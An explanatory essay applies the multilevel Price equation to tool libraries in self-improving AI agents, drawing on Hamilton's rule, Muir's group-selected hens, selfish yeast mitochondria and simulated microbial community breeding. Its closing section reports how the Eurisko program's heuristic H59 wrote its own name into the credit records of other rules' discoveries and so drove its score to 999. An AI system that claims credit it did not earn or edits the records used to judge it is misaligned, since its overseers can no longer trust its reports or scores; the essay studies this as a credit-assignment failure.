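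Suppose two agents hold four tools each. Three of agent 1's tools are helpful to the other tools, but only one of agent 2's is. Let z be 1 for a helpful tool and 0 for any other, and let p be the helpful share in the tool's agent. A tool's fitness is

w = 0.5 + 2p − c z

All tools in an agent benefit from a high p, but only the helpful ones pay the cost c. With c at 0.5, one round looks like this:

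| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful tools | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Copies of each helpful tool | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Copies of each other tool | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Average copies per tool | 1.625 | 0.875 |
| Helpful share afterwards | 69% | 14% |

The half copies are averages over many repetitions. The agents' average fitnesses lie 0.375 above and below the overall mean of 1.25, and their shares of helpful tools lie 0.25 above and below one half. The between-agent term is therefore 0.375 × 0.25, or +0.094. Inside each agent, the variance of z is 0.1875 and a helpful tool leaves half a copy fewer than the others, so the within-agent term is −0.5 × 0.1875, or −0.094, which cancels the between-agent term.

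Counting the tools confirms this. The eight tools become ten, of which five are helpful, so the overall share of helpful tools is still one half. The share falls within both agents, from 75 to 69 percent in agent 1 and from 25 to 14 percent in agent 2. Agent 1's growth offsets these declines, because it has the higher share and grows to 6.5 tools while agent 2 shrinks to 3.5. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

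The balance doesn't last if both agents continue under the same rule. The overall share rises to 51 percent in the second round, then falls to 49 percent in the third and 43 percent in the fourth. By then agent 2 has nearly disappeared, and with it most of the variation between agents. Selection between agents depends on this variation but also uses it up, unless something renews it.

### Benefit, cost and the share of variance between agents

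For the general condition, write a tool's fitness as w = a + b p − c z, where b is the benefit that goes with the helpful share. Let V_b be the variance of p between agents, V_w the average variance of z within them, and V_t the total, which is V_b + V_w. An agent's average fitness is a + (b − c)p, so the between-agent term is (b − c)V_b. The within-agent term is −c V_w. Their sum is

b V_b − c V_t

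Helpful tools therefore spread if

b × (V_b / V_t) > c

Selection favours a costly trait when its benefit times the between-agent share of variance exceeds its cost. In the example, the between-agent variance V_b is 0.0625 and the total variance V_t is 0.25, so the share is a quarter. With a benefit of 2, the break-even cost is 0.5.

Biologists will recognise Hamilton's rule, which *The inclusive fitness controversy* states as rb − c > 0, where r is relatedness. *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* derives it from the Price equation in a similar way, by fitting a line that predicts an individual's fitness from its own genes and those of its social partners. In the general version, r measures only statistical association, whether or not family ties cause it. *Natural selection at multiple scales* (Frank, 2025) equates r with V_b/V_t. In that model, helping relatives and selection between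 groups are two descriptions of the same thing.

Some variation between agents arises by chance. If tools are assigned at random to agents of size n, the expected share V_b/V_t is 1/n, or a quarter for agents of four. In such an agent, a helpful tool raises p by a quarter and so receives a quarter of b. In the example this is 0.5, exactly what the tool gives up by helping. It still loses ground to its neighbours because they receive the same 0.5 and give up nothing for it. A tool that gives up more than it gets back can spread only if helpful tools cluster in the same agents more than they would by chance.

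Timing matters too. An agent might prune its tools after every task, while its operator compares whole agents once a month. Frank models this with a trait that improves an individual's standing in its group but reduces the group's output. If competition between groups happens s times as often as competition within them, the competitive share of effort settles at

(1 − r) / (1 − r + r s)

With r at one half and equal frequencies, this is 0.5. If groups compete only a tenth as often, it is 0.91.

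### A lone agent

Most people who build a self-improving agent run only one. With no variation between agents, V_b and the between-agent term are both zero, which leaves only −c V_w. If being helpful makes a tool leave even slightly fewer copies, helpful tools decline, however large the benefit b is to the agent.

When Agent 1 is alone, every round favours the tools that leave the most copies and makes the library worse. The share of helpful tools falls from 75 percent to 69, 62, 54, 45, 34 and 23 percent in six rounds. The average number of copies per tool falls from 1.63 in the first round to 0.84 in the seventh, by which point the library is shrinking.

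This result assumes that helping others lowers a tool's own score, but a designer can change how tools are scored. If the score credits a tool for what it does for others, c falls and may turn negative, in which case the within-agent term favours helpful tools. Credit assignment, the procedure that divides a result among the components that took part in it, therefore matters more for a lone agent than for a population. A rewriter that puts helpful behaviour back into the tools can also offset the loss through the transmission term.

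The designer can instead create the missing term by having one program hold several versions of its library and select among them, much as poultry breeders have selected whole cages of hens. Builders of classifier systems, which are learning programs made of many small rules, have tried selecting both whole rule sets and single rules.

### When a group counts as one agent

Calling a program with a library "an agent" suggests that all its parts serve one goal. Biologists ask whether this is true of ant colonies, which some call superorganisms. Gardner and Grafen (2009) worked out when one can treat a group as a single individual that maximises its fitness. Twyman and Gardner (2025), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, extended this theory to colonies with queens and workers.

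The method compares selection with a formal optimisation problem. The group is the decision-maker, its possible forms and behaviours are the options, and its expected reproductive success is the quantity to maximise. Treating the group this way is justified if six correspondences hold between the two:

1. If all groups are at the optimum, selection changes no gene's frequency.
2. If all groups are at the optimum, no rare variant can spread.
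3. If all groups fall equally short of the optimum, selection again changes nothing for the moment.
4. If all groups fall equally short of the optimum, at least one rare variant would spread.
5. If groups differ in how well they do, each gene changes by its covariance with group success.
6. If selection is changing nothing and no variant could spread, every group is at the optimum.

Gardner and Grafen found that all six hold for groups of clones. In groups that suppress internal competition, so that every member has the same expected number of offspring, they found that the fourth and sixth fail, because a rare variant might end up in a group whose other members keep it from doing any good. Twyman and Gardner instead introduced rare variants as whole groups, and think the fourth and sixth might then hold.

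In Twyman and Gardner's model, only the queen reproduces, so there is no selection within the colony. The six correspondences hold whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both determine how the colony behaves. Where workers' genes matter, the queen must be related to the workers, if only slightly. Otherwise a colony may succeed because of its workers' genes without passing them on. If workers can lay eggs, or if several queens share a nest, there is selection within the colony and all six correspondences fail. They note that a single queen rarely monopolises reproduction completely, and that biologists have described this only in some stingless bees and some ants.

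An agent could meet these conditions in similar ways. It could copy every tool equally often, or it could regenerate all its tools each round from one master file, which would correspond to the queen. If a useful tool did not come from that file, copying the successful agent's file would not reproduce the tool. This case corresponds to a queen unrelated to her workers.

An agent with no conflict among its parts still maximises only its own fitness. If its operator uses a poor score to choose which agents to copy, the lack of conflict makes the agent better adapted to that score.

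### Why strong selection between groups may not be enough

When more help is always better for the agent, the condition b V_b/V_t > c suggests that enough competition between agents can always protect helpful tools. But many libraries need a mixture, such as some tools that write answers and some that check them.

*The Replicator Dynamics for Multilevel Selection in Evolutionary Games* (Cooney, 2018) analyses a population of groups whose members either cooperate or defect. Members reproduce within their group according to their own payoffs. Groups copy themselves according to their members' average payoff, and each new group replaces a randomly chosen one. A parameter λ sets the strength of selection between groups relative to selection within them. Cooney lets the number of groups and the size of each group go to infinity, which removes chance from the model.

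In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which defecting always pays the individual more, cooperation survives only if λ exceeds a threshold. If all-cooperator groups do best, nearly every group becomes all-cooperator when λ is large enough. If a mixture does best, both the average group and the most common kind of group have fewer cooperators than that mixture, even as λ goes to infinity. If the best mixture is half cooperators and half defectors, cooperators die out at any λ.

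*A PDE Model for Protocell Evolution and the Origin of Chromosomes* (Cooney, Rossine and colleagues, 2021) reports that the population's average payoff can't exceed the payoff of a group made up entirely of cooperators, and calls this limit the shadow of lower-level selection. This is roughly because selection inside a mixed group always lowers its share of cooperators. Today's good mixtures therefore descend from groups that had more cooperators than is ideal, and the population as a whole can grow no faster than those groups.

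Their own model concerns protocells, the simple compartments of genes that may have preceded living cells. A "slow" gene benefits its cell, while a "fast" gene copies itself more quickly inside it. A cell with a share x of slow genes reproduces at a rate that depends on

G(x) = x(1 − ηx)

where η, between 0 and 1, measures how much the cell needs both genes. At η = 0.75, the best cell has two thirds slow genes and a G of 0.33. A cell with only slow genes has a G of 0.25, and that is the ceiling on the population's average. At η = 1, the best mixture is half and half, but a cell with only slow genes doesn't benefit at all, so the ceiling is zero. Any advantage of the fast gene, however slight, then eliminates the slow one.

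By analogy, if an agent needs as many checkers as writers and writers get copied slightly more often, copying only the best agents would not keep the checkers from disappearing. But real libraries are small and agents invent new tools, and Cooney's model includes neither feature. Cooney and colleagues cite earlier models in which chance allows both genes to persist, particularly when cells contain an intermediate number of them. A cell with very few genes can lose one kind entirely when it divides, while in a cell with very many, the faster-copying gene takes over. The infinite limit is therefore more useful as a warning about large libraries with little invention than as a forecast for an agent with twenty tools.

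### Binding parts together

Cooney and colleagues then added a third kind of gene to the protocell, a "dimer" made of one slow and one fast gene that copy together, like a very simple chromosome. They showed mathematically that competition between dimers and fast genes can preserve both functions where competition between separate slow and fast genes can't. They relied on numerical simulations for all three kinds together, which also showed coexistence. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry had earlier given another reason for genes to link, which is that linkage makes a cell with few genes less likely to lose one when it divides. In their model, linked genes could spread even though they copied at half the speed.

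If a writer and its checker are bound into one package that the agent copies or deletes whole, neither can leave more copies than the other. The package is then the component that can differ in fitness, and the covariance within it between part and copy number is zero.

In the eight-tool example, suppose each agent instead copies its whole library as a unit, at the same average rates as before, 1.625 and 0.875. The within-agent term disappears and the between-agent term stays at +0.094. Dividing by the average fitness of 1.25 gives a rise of 0.075 in the helpful share, which goes from 50 to 57.5 percent in one round instead of staying at 50.

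If a lone agent bound all its tools into one package, all selection would stop, including the deletion of bad tools. Smaller packages are more useful. The two "agents" of the example could equally be two packages inside one agent, if the benefits of help stay within the package. The agent would then have a between-package term but still no between-agent term. The drawback is hitchhiking, in which a useless tool in a good package gets copied as often as the other tools in it.

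### Three ways to split the same change

The biologists Lorraine Heisler and John Damuth proposed contextual analysis in 1987, a rival to the two-level Price equation for dividing selection between levels. It predicts each individual's fitness from its own trait and its group's average trait together. Individual selection is the slope for the individual's own trait times the total variance, and group selection is the slope for the group average times the variance between groups.

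For the eight tools these slopes are −0.5 and 2, so contextual analysis gives −0.125 for individual selection and +0.125 for group selection, where the Price split gave −0.094 and +0.094. Lehtonen, in *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory*, discusses a third method, the neighbour approach, which leaves the individual out of its own group average. Both terms are then zero, because a helpful tool gets back exactly what it loses by helping, and helpful and unhelpful tools have equally helpful neighbours on average. All three methods give the same total but divide it differently between the two terms.

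*Identifying Causes of Social Evolution* (2021) compares the Price split with contextual analysis by looking at the cases each gets wrong. The Price split fails when a trait has no effect on others. Suppose a fast tool leaves one extra copy whatever other tools the agent has, and agent 1 has three fast tools while agent 2 has one. The Price split attributes a quarter of the selection to competition between agents, only because fast tools are more common in agent 1. Contextual analysis correctly finds no group effect.

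Contextual analysis fails under soft selection, in which every group leaves the same number of offspring and members compete for a fixed number of places. Selection is soft in this sense if every agent always keeps exactly four tools. A tool's survival then depends on how good the agent's other tools are, so contextual analysis detects group selection even though no agent leaves more tools than another. The Price split correctly gives zero group selection. Some biologists disagree and count soft selection as group selection because the group does affect individual fitness.

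In his 2006 book *Evolution and the Levels of Selection*, the philosopher Samir Okasha judged contextual analysis "on balance preferable", but he had also described a genetic case that it handles badly. Each organism carries two copies of a gene, and AA, AB and BB organisms produce 4, 3 and 2 sex cells. In AB organisms, A gets into two of the three, which is more than its fair share. Every A then leaves two copies and every B leaves one, whichever partner it has, so contextual analysis finds no selection between organisms, even though some reproduce more than others.

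*Identifying Causes of Social Evolution* traces the disagreement to different assumptions about causes. Contextual analysis assumes that a trait has the same effect on its bearer in any group. The Price split assumes that the trait determines how well its bearer competes against the other members of its group. Statistics alone can't settle which is true, but an experiment might. Among water striders, a kind of pond insect, aggressive males win more matings but drive females away from the whole patch. Researchers could stop females from leaving and test whether a male's success still depends on how aggressive his rivals are. If it does, that would favour the Price split, and if it doesn't, contextual analysis would be the better choice. The paper concedes that in some cases neither set of assumptions may fit.

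The equivalent test for an agent would be to give each tool standard inputs instead of output from the other tools in its library. Any effect those tools still have on whether it survives must then come from competition for places in the library.

In *Group selection and contextual analysis*, Earnshaw defends contextual analysis when a group's fitness means its number of offspring individuals, and finds the Price split suitable when it means its number of offspring groups. He adds that in some cases no fact determines how much of the change belongs to each level. Bourrat objects that neither method describes levels that can vary independently. In the eight-tool example, if agent 2's one helpful tool leaves 1.5 copies instead of 0.5, the within-agent term rises from −0.094 to zero, but the between-agent term also falls from +0.094 to +0.063. A designer therefore cannot assume that the two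 terms can be adjusted one at a time.

### Does the equation explain anything?

A more basic objection applies to the Price equation at any number of levels. The equation is an identity, so it fits any data. *The problem with the price equation* (2020) argues that, because of this generality, the equation's terms have a sensible interpretation for certain simple linear models but not in general. The economist Matthijs van Veelen, the equation's most persistent critic, had earlier objected, with colleagues, that its "covariance" isn't a covariance, because in statistics that term applies to probability models.

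Frank replied to the complaint about the word "covariance". Statisticians usually have a sample and want to learn about a larger population, but Price was describing the total change in a whole population. Covariance can legitimately be calculated for a whole population, a sample or a model of a random process, as long as nobody confuses the three. Frank's reading fits an agent with a complete log of its library. It doesn't answer the worry about meaning, because a correctly calculated covariance may not reflect a cause.

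Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, makes that worry more precise. He derives a Generalized Price equation, which yields a Price-like equation for every model of how fitness depends on traits. All of these equations are identities, but only the one that matches the true model has terms with a useful meaning. He thinks the literature borrowed terms such as "regression coefficient" from statistics without the usual concern about whether the model is right.

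Two tools that work only as a pair show what can go wrong. Suppose agents hold two tools each, put together at random, and a tool's fitness is

w = 1 − 0.3z + z x

where x is 1 if its partner also has the trait. The trait costs 0.3 and brings in 1 when both tools have it. Now fit a straight-line model without the product z x. If a fifth of all tools have the trait, the fitted cost is 0.1 and the fitted benefit to the partner is 0.2. If half have it, the fitted cost is −0.2 and the fitted benefit is 0.5. Both fits give the correct direction of selection, but nothing about the tools has changed. The "cost" and "benefit" mostly reflect how common the trait is.

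Many biologists accept coefficients that shift in this way because Hamilton's rule then holds in every case. In van Veelen's framework, shifting coefficients come from a misspecified model. Including the interaction corrects the model and gives a longer rule with the constant values 0.3 and 1. The commentary *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* welcomes the added realism but points out that his method, like the older version, needs the outcome of selection as an input, so it doesn't predict that outcome. The advantage of his method is that its parameters describe the interaction.

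Defenders of the Price equation claim less for it than its critics sometimes suppose. Gardner blames its combination of simplicity and generality for misunderstandings about what it states and how to use it. *The Value of Price* agrees that the equation explains nothing by itself, and compares it to Galileo's description of motion, which specifies what a theory of forces has to account for. Frank distinguishes explanation from calculation and wants both. A simple model that isolates opposing forces, such as competition within and between groups, can explain why a trait settles where it does, and a detailed model can calculate the path it takes.

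The critics are right that a log of copies and deletions cannot show whether a tool helps its neighbours. In the eight-tool example, b and c were causes because the fitness rule was given in advance, but in a real agent they would be slopes fitted to the events in the log. Finding out whether a tool helps its neighbours would require adding it to some libraries and removing it from others.

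## Hens, yeast and microbial communities bred by the group

The number of eggs a caged hen lays depends partly on how her cagemates treat her. Hens peck each other, sometimes fatally, and farms have usually trimmed their beaks to limit the damage. According to *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, the most productive hens in a coop are also the nastiest, so breeding from them can lower the coop's total output.

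Breeders traditionally kept hens in individual cages and chose the best layers, according to the US Department of Agriculture's Agricultural Research Service. A hen that lives alone can't harm other hens, so her egg count doesn't reflect how she treats them.

### Choosing cages instead of hens

In 1982 the geneticist William Muir began breeding White Leghorn hens by the cage. As Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, describes, each cage held hens with the same father, and he kept or rejected the whole family according to how the cage performed. For comparison, he maintained an unselected line with about as many breeders, housed one hen to a cage. The selected line changed a great deal between its second and sixth generations:

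| Selected line, in shared cages | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived in the year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per living hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Total egg mass per hen | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

Eggs per hen housed is averaged over every hen that started the year, including those that died. It rose 2.6-fold, mostly because the hens survived about twice as long. They also laid about 30 percent more eggs per day of life. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation, while the daily laying rate was still rising by 4 percent a generation.

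In the unselected line, whose hens lived alone, 9.1 percent died in a year. The selected hens survived as well in groups. But this comparison doesn't show how much of the fall in deaths came from selection, because the two lines were caged differently and conditions may have changed over the years.

In a companion paper on the hens' behaviour, Craig and Muir (1996) compared the selected line after seven generations with the unselected stock it came from and a commercial strain. Hens from each stock, all with untrimmed beaks, filled 48 twelve-hen cages as well as single cages. For three such lines in communal cages, the USDA Agricultural Research Service gives annual death rates of 20 percent for the selected hens, 54 percent for the unselected ones and 89 percent for the commercial ones.

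The difference between 20 and 54 percent is good evidence that Muir's selection worked. The commercial hens, whose ancestors had been chosen for production, fared worse in groups than the unselected hens, as we would expect if individual selection favours bullies. But the commercial strain also had different ancestors, and none of the three stocks was bred from Muir's original birds by choosing the best individual layers, so part of the gap between the commercial and unselected hens may be due to ancestry.

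Muir changed both terms of the two-level Price equation. The within-cage term disappeared because he kept or rejected each family whole, so a hen who out-laid her sisters by bullying them gained no extra descendants. The between-cage term grew because he housed relatives together. If n birds share a cage and their relatedness is r, the expected share of genetic variance that lies between cages is

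r + (1 − r)/n

The Christian Science Monitor's *Kinder, Gentler Hens For the '90s* describes the families as half-sisters, for whom r is normally a quarter. With nine hens to a cage, the between-cage share is then one third, compared with one ninth for random groups.

### Kinship or effects on neighbours

Muir called his method group selection in 1996. In *Improving animal well-being through genetic selection*, Muir and Craig (1998) described breeding such a strain by "a kin selection method". The two names are equivalent in Frank's model, but that leaves open whether the method needed the group members to be relatives.

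Animal breeders' explanation is social genetic effects, meaning the effects of one animal's genes on its neighbours. Whether a hen gets pecked to death depends on her attackers' genes as well as her own. *Genetic parameters for social effects on survival in cannibalistic layers* gives heritabilities of only 3.2 to 9.9 percent for mortality, and warns that breeding methods that ignore social effects can increase it. With so little heritable variation, ordinary selection would hardly have cut deaths as fast as Muir did. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* infers from the speed of his results that hens differed substantially in the genes that affect their cagemates' survival.

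The same review describes an experiment by Michael Wade on flour beetles in groups assembled at random. Selecting whole groups for large or small population size worked in both directions, while selecting individuals did not. Group members therefore don't have to be related for selection to work, provided the breeder selects whole groups.

Whether cagemates are related matters much more if the breeder chooses individuals. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* describes a test in which breeders selected Japanese quail, kept in 16-bird cages, for weight at 43 days. They used the same statistical method in two lines and changed only the housing, caging half-siblings together in one line and random birds in the other. The response was about ten times as large with half-siblings, and with random cagemates it could not be distinguished from zero. Deaths from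 fighting and cannibalism were 6.6 percent in the family cages and 8.5 percent in the random ones. A quail that lives with relatives grows badly if birds like it hold back their cagemates' growth, so its own weight is some evidence of its effect on others.

An earlier quail experiment, reported in *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime*, added that effect to the score directly. Breeders rated birds in one line by their genes' estimated effect on both their own growth and their cagemates' growth, and birds in a second line by their own growth alone. Over 23 rounds of selection, weight in the first line rose by about half a gram per round. In the second line, weight did not rise and deaths increased. Selection in that line had favoured birds with more potential for growth but had also made them more harmful to their cagemates, and the two changes cancelled out.

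Social effects therefore explain what Muir's hens inherited, and family housing helps explain why he could select for it so quickly. The two explanations are compatible, because housing relatives together is one way to make a hen's effect on others show up in the numbers a breeder uses. The quail breeders instead estimated that effect for each bird.

### Defective mitochondria in yeast

In yeast, each cell is a group, and the mitochondrial genomes inside it are the competing parts. Mitochondria let a cell respire, or use oxygen to release energy, and they carry many copies of their own DNA. Some mutations destroy the ability to respire but give the damaged DNA a copying advantage. The damaged copies can then spread inside a cell even though they slow its growth.

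Taylor, Zeyl and Cooke (2002), in *Conflicting levels of selection in the accumulation of mitochondrial defects*, built yeast strains whose cells contained both intact and defective mitochondrial DNA. They grew these strains in cultures with different effective population sizes, a measure of how strongly chance determines which cells leave descendants. Selection favoured faster-growing cells without the experimenters choosing them. The inability to respire evolved only in small populations.

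Population size affects how much cells can differ. In a large culture, some cells carry fewer defective genomes than others and leave more descendants. If one randomly chosen cell founds each new culture, the between-cell term starts at zero, as it does for a lone agent, but defective genomes can still gain on intact ones inside the cell. Taylor and colleagues weakened the between-cell term by keeping yeast populations small, and the yeast lost the ability to respire.

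They also tracked mitochondrial mutations that give resistance to the antibiotic chloramphenicol. These mutations showed no tendency to become more or less common in any of the cultures. Small populations evidently don't favour mitochondrial mutations in general, so chance is a poor explanation for the spread of the defective DNA.

Phillips, Coleman-Hulbert and colleagues (2015), in *Selfish Mitochondrial DNA Proliferates and Diversifies in Small, but not Large*, populations, found a similar pattern in a nematode worm. They kept 120 lines for up to 50 generations, with 30 lines at each of four population sizes. In these worms, one well-known defective form of mitochondrial DNA has a transmission advantage of only about 1 percent per generation. The team looked for other defective forms, in which different stretches of DNA were missing:

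| Worms per generation | Lines with new defective forms |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11 of 30 |
| 10 | 7 of 30 |
| 100 | 1 of 30 |
| 1,000 | 0 of 30 |

Some of these forms were probably already present at low levels when the experiment began. The team also tested DNA from pools of worms, so a form confined to a few worms in a large population would have been hard to detect. But that difficulty can't easily explain why the known defect became less common in some of the largest populations. In one strain at the largest population size, 6 of 25 samples looked free of the defect in the first 20 generations, compared with 12 of 25 from generation 30 onwards.

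Selection inside cells also needs variation, which mating can supply by combining mitochondria from two parents. Jasmin and Zeyl (2014), in *Rapid Evolution of Cheating Mitochondrial Genomes in Small Yeast Populations*, found that few spontaneous mitochondrial defects spread at the cell's expense. But when they forced yeast to mate with unrelated partners, mitochondrial genomes that spread this way evolved even in populations that they repeatedly reduced to small numbers.

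Faster copying may be only one reason that defective mitochondrial DNA (mtDNA) prevails after mating. *Inheritance bias of deletion-harbouring mtDNA in yeast* (2025) examined 22 yeast strains with defective mtDNA and found that their cells contained more copies of mtDNA than healthy cells do. A defective parent can therefore contribute most of the offspring's mtDNA before any competition takes place.

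Cells can also counter the problem from within, but this is difficult because the products of respiration are shared. *Friend turned foe* notes that when a defect reduces a cell's respiration, all of its mitochondrial genomes may suffer, including those without the defect. Selection inside the cell can remove the defective genomes only if their effects stay close to them. *Local mitochondrial physiology defined by mtDNA quality guides purifying selection* (2026) presents evidence that this happens in yeast. It leaves open whether poorly working regions fail to import the proteins needed to copy their DNA, or whether the cell passes better-working mitochondria to its daughters.

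### Choosing the best microbial community

*Artificial selection improves pollutant degradation by bacterial communities* recounts two studies from 2000 in which William Swenson and colleagues bred entire natural communities of microbes. In one experiment, they grew plants in pots of soil, chose pots by the weight of the plants, and used soil from those pots to start the next round. Later experimenters selected communities for traits such as causing plants to flower early and breaking down water contaminants. Marine Biological Laboratory's *How Do You Domesticate a Microbial Ecosystem?* describes the results as modest at best, with short-term fluctuations often much larger than any lasting effect of selection. In *The effectiveness of artificial microbial community selection*, Yu, Zhang and Zhang (2023) found that responses varied widely across published experiments.

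Xie, Yuan and Shou (2019), in *Simulations reveal challenges to artificial community selection and possible strategies for success*, used a computer model to find out what goes wrong. Their simulated communities contained two species, a Helper and a Manufacturer. The Helper digested farm waste and released a by-product that the Manufacturer needed for growth. The Manufacturer put part of its potential growth into making a valuable product. The breeder wanted as much of the product as possible, but Manufacturer cells that made less of it grew faster.

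Each of 100 communities began with about 100 cells and could grow roughly 70-fold in a round. The simulated breeder measured the product, chose the best communities and divided them into 100 new ones. Output would have been highest if Manufacturers put 41 percent of their potential growth into the product. They started below that level, so selection between communities had to raise their investment against selection within communities, which lowered it. In a control that chose communities at random, production fell to zero.

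Choosing the best community and using it to start 60 to 70 of the next 100 prevented this collapse but barely improved production, because pipetting divided the communities unevenly. A transfer that averages 100 cells may contain anywhere from 70 to 130, and the ratio of the two species varies too. A community that started with more cells, or with more Helpers, made more product regardless of how much its Manufacturers invested. In one round that the team examined, the winner's Manufacturers invested less than those of the median community. It won because of its starting numbers, which its offspring would not inherit.

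In the two-level equation, this luck reduced the covariance between a community's investment and the number of new communities it produced. The most effective remedy was to give every new community fixed amounts of both species, which a cell-sorting machine could do. Investment and production then rose nearly to their best possible levels. Fixing only the total or only the ratio produced no improvement.

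Gentler selection also helped. When the ten best communities each started ten new ones, production improved somewhat even with pipetting, because communities with good Manufacturers could still reproduce after an unlucky start. Any cut-off from the top 5 percent to the top 50 percent gave some improvement, but the top 2 percent did not. Once fixed starting mixtures had removed the luck, choosing the single best community worked better than choosing the best ten. When errors in measuring the product were about 5 percent, fixed mixtures were mostly enough, but at 10 percent the breeder needed both fixed mixtures and gentler selection.

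In another version, the Helper could evolve to grow much faster than the Manufacturer. When selection between communities was ineffective, Helpers did so and nearly eliminated the Manufacturers. Under effective selection, Helpers continued to grow slowly, because communities with too many of them made little product and left few offspring. Slow-growing Helpers benefited because their descendants stayed with the descendants of the Manufacturers they had not crowded out. The breeder preserved this association by never mixing chosen communities before dividing them. Kinship between Helpers and Manufacturers can't explain the slow growth, since they are different species.

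### Which mixtures a breeder can reach and hold

Sometimes the breeder's goal is a particular mixture of cell types. Lee, Shou and Park (2025), in *Rafting a waterfall*, simulated ten communities of slow-growing and fast-growing cells, each founded by 1,000 cells. The fast cells grew 6 percent faster, and slow cells occasionally mutated into fast ones. After each round, the breeder chose the community closest to a target mixture and founded ten new ones from it.

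Selection could reach a target of 90 percent fast cells from any starting point. It could not reach intermediate targets, and the communities settled at about 70 percent fast cells instead. It could reach targets with few fast cells only if the communities already had few at the start. Lee and colleagues compare this to a raft, which can stay above a waterfall or go down it but can't climb back up.

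This happens because selection inside a community is strongest when both types are common. With these settings, the share of fast cells in a community that starts with half rises by about 3.6 percentage points during growth. Chance differences in the founding cells and their growth make this share vary between communities, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The lowest of ten communities is typically 1.5 standard deviations below the average, so choosing it removes about 3.3 points, slightly less than growth added. At 90 percent fast cells, growth adds only 1.2 points and choosing the lowest community removes about 1.8, so the breeder can reduce the share of fast cells, but only until the two effects balance.

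Smaller founding numbers shift that balance because small samples differ more from one another. Every target could be reached with 700 or fewer founding cells per community. Shorter growth periods also expanded the range of possible targets because fast cells had less time to outgrow the others. Adding communities had a weaker effect. Going from ten communities to a hundred moves the lowest one from about 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations below the average, roughly the same effect as cutting the founding number by 63 percent.

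In Cooney's model of very large groups, selection between groups could preserve a useful mixture only up to a limit. Lee and colleagues' breeder can do better because small communities keep producing new differences by chance. But the breeder must choose again every round, because fast-growing cells keep increasing their share even after the community reaches the target. Lee and colleagues cite earlier simulations with a more stable outcome, in which two competing species used up a shared resource in each round. The species eventually evolved in ways that held their ratio near the target, so competition within the community helped maintain that ratio.

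Xie and colleagues reduced chance variation in the starting mixture, while Lee and colleagues benefited from it, because offspring communities inherited the variation only in Lee's model. In Xie's model, a lucky species ratio disappeared by the next round, so it only obscured the differences in investment. In Lee's, a community with fewer fast cells passed on its mixture, which the breeder wanted. Lee's breeder therefore did better by choosing the single best community than by choosing the top 5 percent.

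The best growth period also depends on the setting. Xie and colleagues found that a somewhat longer period could help if it nearly exhausted the food supply, because communities with unlucky starts then had time to catch up. In Lee's model the food never ran out, so extra time benefited only the fast cells. Neither result can be used directly to set the growth period for communities with many more species. *Artificially selecting microbial communities*, a commentary on Xie's work, notes that natural communities contain orders of magnitude more species, with unknown interactions.

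A breeder can also create differences between communities deliberately. Vessman, Guridi-Fernández and colleagues (2026), in *Novel artificial selection method improves function of simulated microbial communities*, tested a method called disassembly selection on simulated microbes that break down toxins but grow more slowly as a result. The breeder makes communities from known combinations of species, lets the communities compete, and regularly reshuffles the combinations. This improved the breakdown of toxins. Reshuffling increases the variance between communities, so the breeder doesn't have to rely on chance differences from sampling, but it can also break up combinations that work well.

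## Eurisko and the rule that claimed credit for others' discoveries

Unlike Muir's hens, which could lower each other's egg counts but not alter his records, the parts of a program can sometimes change the records kept on them. Eurisko, a program of the late 1970s and early 1980s, wrote its own rules of thumb, scored them and deleted the poor ones. Its rules could also edit almost any part of the program, including the records of which rule had discovered what.

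The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat wanted Eurisko to make discoveries in many fields (*EURISKO*, 1983). His earlier program, AM, had found mathematical concepts by modifying short pieces of code. But AM's rules never changed, and it stopped producing good ideas as its concepts moved away from the ones those rules were written for. Eurisko was meant to improve its rules as it ran.

### Rules that work on rules

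Eurisko stored all its knowledge as units, which are records with named slots. A unit could describe a mathematical operation, a weapon or a heuristic (a rule of thumb for what to do under certain conditions). Because heuristics were units too, one heuristic could examine, copy, modify or delete another. Some generated new units, some judged them and some pruned them.

A heuristic's Worth slot held its score, a number from 0 to 1,000. Another slot, MyCreator, named the person who had typed the unit in or the heuristic that had produced it.

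*Starting EURISKO* (Lenat, 1981) records a run from 20 March 1981 in which every task on the program's to-do list had a priority and a label naming the rules to credit. For instance, a search for examples of perfect squares had priority 825 and credited rule H7, which proposes such a search for any concept that has no examples yet. When rule H1 proposed a task, its code set the task's priority to the average of H1's Worth and the Worth of the concept involved. A rule with a high Worth therefore had its proposals carried out sooner.

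The log also contains the code of a pruning rule, described as "Kill a concept that leads to lots of garbage". The credit labels determined blame as well as reward, because this rule looked up which rules had credit for newly created units and picked out those whose products had found no use. If a rule's Worth had fallen to 175 or less, the pruning rule applied a set of "hindsight rules" to it and then deleted it.

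### A bad copy of H12

Lenat describes one case in which this worked as intended. Rule H12 had often been useful, and another heuristic recommended generalizing anything with such a record. H12's quick preliminary test for possible relevance required several conditions to hold at once. Eurisko replaced the test's AND with OR, making a variant in which any one condition was enough.

The variant passed its preliminary test much more often than H12, but it was truly relevant no more often, and the test ran no faster. Eurisko deleted the variant and wrote several new rules, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in a rule's conditions, another prohibited generalizing the preliminary test, and a third prohibited changing the main connective in any slot.

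Most of these rules were too sweeping, so Eurisko followed each only some of the time and recorded how it performed. The first rule and a version of the second became permanent. In terms of the Price equation, deleting the variant was selection, while the new rules improved the transmission term because they changed how Eurisko would rewrite rules in future.

### H59

H59 was one of the first heuristics that Eurisko produced. Its Worth quickly rose to 999, almost the maximum. Lenat and his colleagues were excited, but when they read the rule they couldn't see what was so good about it. They monitored it carefully and found that whenever another rule produced a conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The program then rewarded H59 as if it had helped.

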